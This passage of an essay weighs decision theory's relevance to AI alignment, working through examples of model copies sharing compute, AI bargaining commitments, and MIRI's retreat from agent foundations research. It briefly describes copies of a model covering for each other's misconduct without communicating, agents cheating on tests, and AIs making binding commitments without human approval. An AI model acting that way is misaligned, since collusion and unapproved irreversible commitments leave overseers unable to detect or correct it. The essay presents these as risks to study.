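The correlation could arise because better reasoners see that evidential decision theory is correct, but it could also come from the models' training data or how companies trained them. The experiments on moral judgement also showed that a model's stated view doesn't always predict what it does. To find out whether these attitudes affect what models do, researchers would need to give them real tasks in which cooperating with a copy means giving something up.

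The result may not be good for safety. A model that treats its own choice as evidence about its copies' choices may find it easier to cooperate with them. This helps when copies share work, but it is dangerous when one copy is supposed to report another's misconduct. Two copies could protect each other without communicating if each expected the other to reason the same way.

### Many copies of one model

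The prisoner's dilemma between identical programs once seemed far-fetched. Companies now run many copies of the same model, often on the same project, so correlated choices have become an ordinary engineering problem.

Suppose 100 copies of an AI share a server for testing software. A long test saves the copy that runs it 10 minutes of later work but delays each of the other 99 by 0.2 minutes. If each copy cares only about its own task, causal decision theory recommends the long test, because it saves that copy 10 minutes whatever the others do. But if all 100 run long tests, each saves 10 minutes and loses 19.8 to the others' tests. Evidential decision theory treats a copy's choice as evidence of what the others will choose. It recommends against the long test if each of the others is more than about 51 percentage points (10/19.8) more likely to run one when that copy does than when it doesn't.

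It isn't obvious how large that increase is. Copies see different information, and developers usually add some randomness to their answers. If everyone knows that the model randomly chooses the long test 70% of the time, one copy's choice reveals nothing about the next copy's. Now suppose that the rate is either 90% or 10%, and both are equally likely. A copy that chooses the long test should now think the higher rate 90% likely. It should expect any other copy to choose the long test with probability

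0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

If it chooses the short test, the probability is 18%. The difference is 64 points, so evidential reasoning favours the short test. The copies' choices are correlated here only because nobody knows the model's general tendency, and developers could measure that tendency by running the model many times.

Developers can also avoid the puzzle by telling every copy to minimise the total delay. A long test then adds 19.8 minutes of delay to save 10, so even a causal reasoner will reject it. This is Schwarz's remedy of changing the agent's goal. It works well inside one company, but less well if copies of the same model negotiate for two competing customers, who don't want their agents to share a goal. The model's developer then influences how both sides bargain, whether or not anyone at the company has thought about decision theory.

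### Can the rest wait?

Someone could accept all this and still think that alignment researchers were right to neglect the deeper theory. Today's agents rarely face near-perfect predictors, and researchers can measure how copies behave without agreeing on a theory of rationality. If people build AI that is trustworthy and wiser than they are, it could work on acausal trade and the remaining puzzles far more skillfully than they can. On this view, researchers should spend their limited time on getting to that point safely.

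The usual reply is that an AI might make a binding commitment before it becomes wise. Suppose two AIs have to divide 10 units. If both wait and negotiate, each gets 5. If only one commits itself to demanding 7, the other gives in and takes 3. If both commit, neither gets anything. Each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will commit:

- *commit:* 0.7 × 7 = 4.9
- *wait:* 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4

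Both therefore commit and get nothing. A wiser successor can't take the commitment back, because a threat that its maker can withdraw wouldn't have worked. Soares and Fallenstein had a related worry that an AI with a faulty decision theory would repair only part of the fault.

This reply supports a fairly small research programme. Developers don't need a complete decision theory to stop an AI from making binding commitments without human approval. The AI would sometimes get 3 units when it could have had 7, but that is a small loss for keeping the question open. It is harder to recognise commitments that nobody intended, such as a habit of never backing down that a model picks up in training. Arb Research lists an agent foundations publication about which basic questions aligned AIs should work on before they make irreversible decisions, and research of that kind makes waiting safer.

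### Were these good reasons to stop?

The original dispute was about how much weight alignment research should give to decision theory. Some researchers thought they had to solve its problems before anyone could build a safe AI. MIRI stopped working on them because it thought the research probably wouldn't produce results in time. If so, that is a good reason to put less money and effort into the research, but it doesn't show that people can build a safe AI without the results. MIRI concluded that governments should halt the development of more advanced AI, which is what someone might recommend if the missing theory really were necessary.

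The best argument for the research was that people who can't say what a good decision is, even for a choice between $5 and $10, don't understand agents well enough to build safe ones. Nobody has answered this directly. Companies have since built capable agents without solving the puzzle, so the theory wasn't needed to make agents useful. These agents' known failures, such as cheating on tests, also don't seem to come from confusion about what would happen if they acted differently. This is some evidence that the gap in understanding is less serious in practice than in theory. But Soares and Fallenstein were worried about much more capable systems that could rewrite themselves, and experience with present agents doesn't cover those.

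Decision theory therefore lost its place mainly because researchers abandoned it. Giving it less priority was reasonable, since progress had been slow and MIRI thought little time was left. Safe AI may also not depend on decision theory, but nobody had established that before most of the researchers left.
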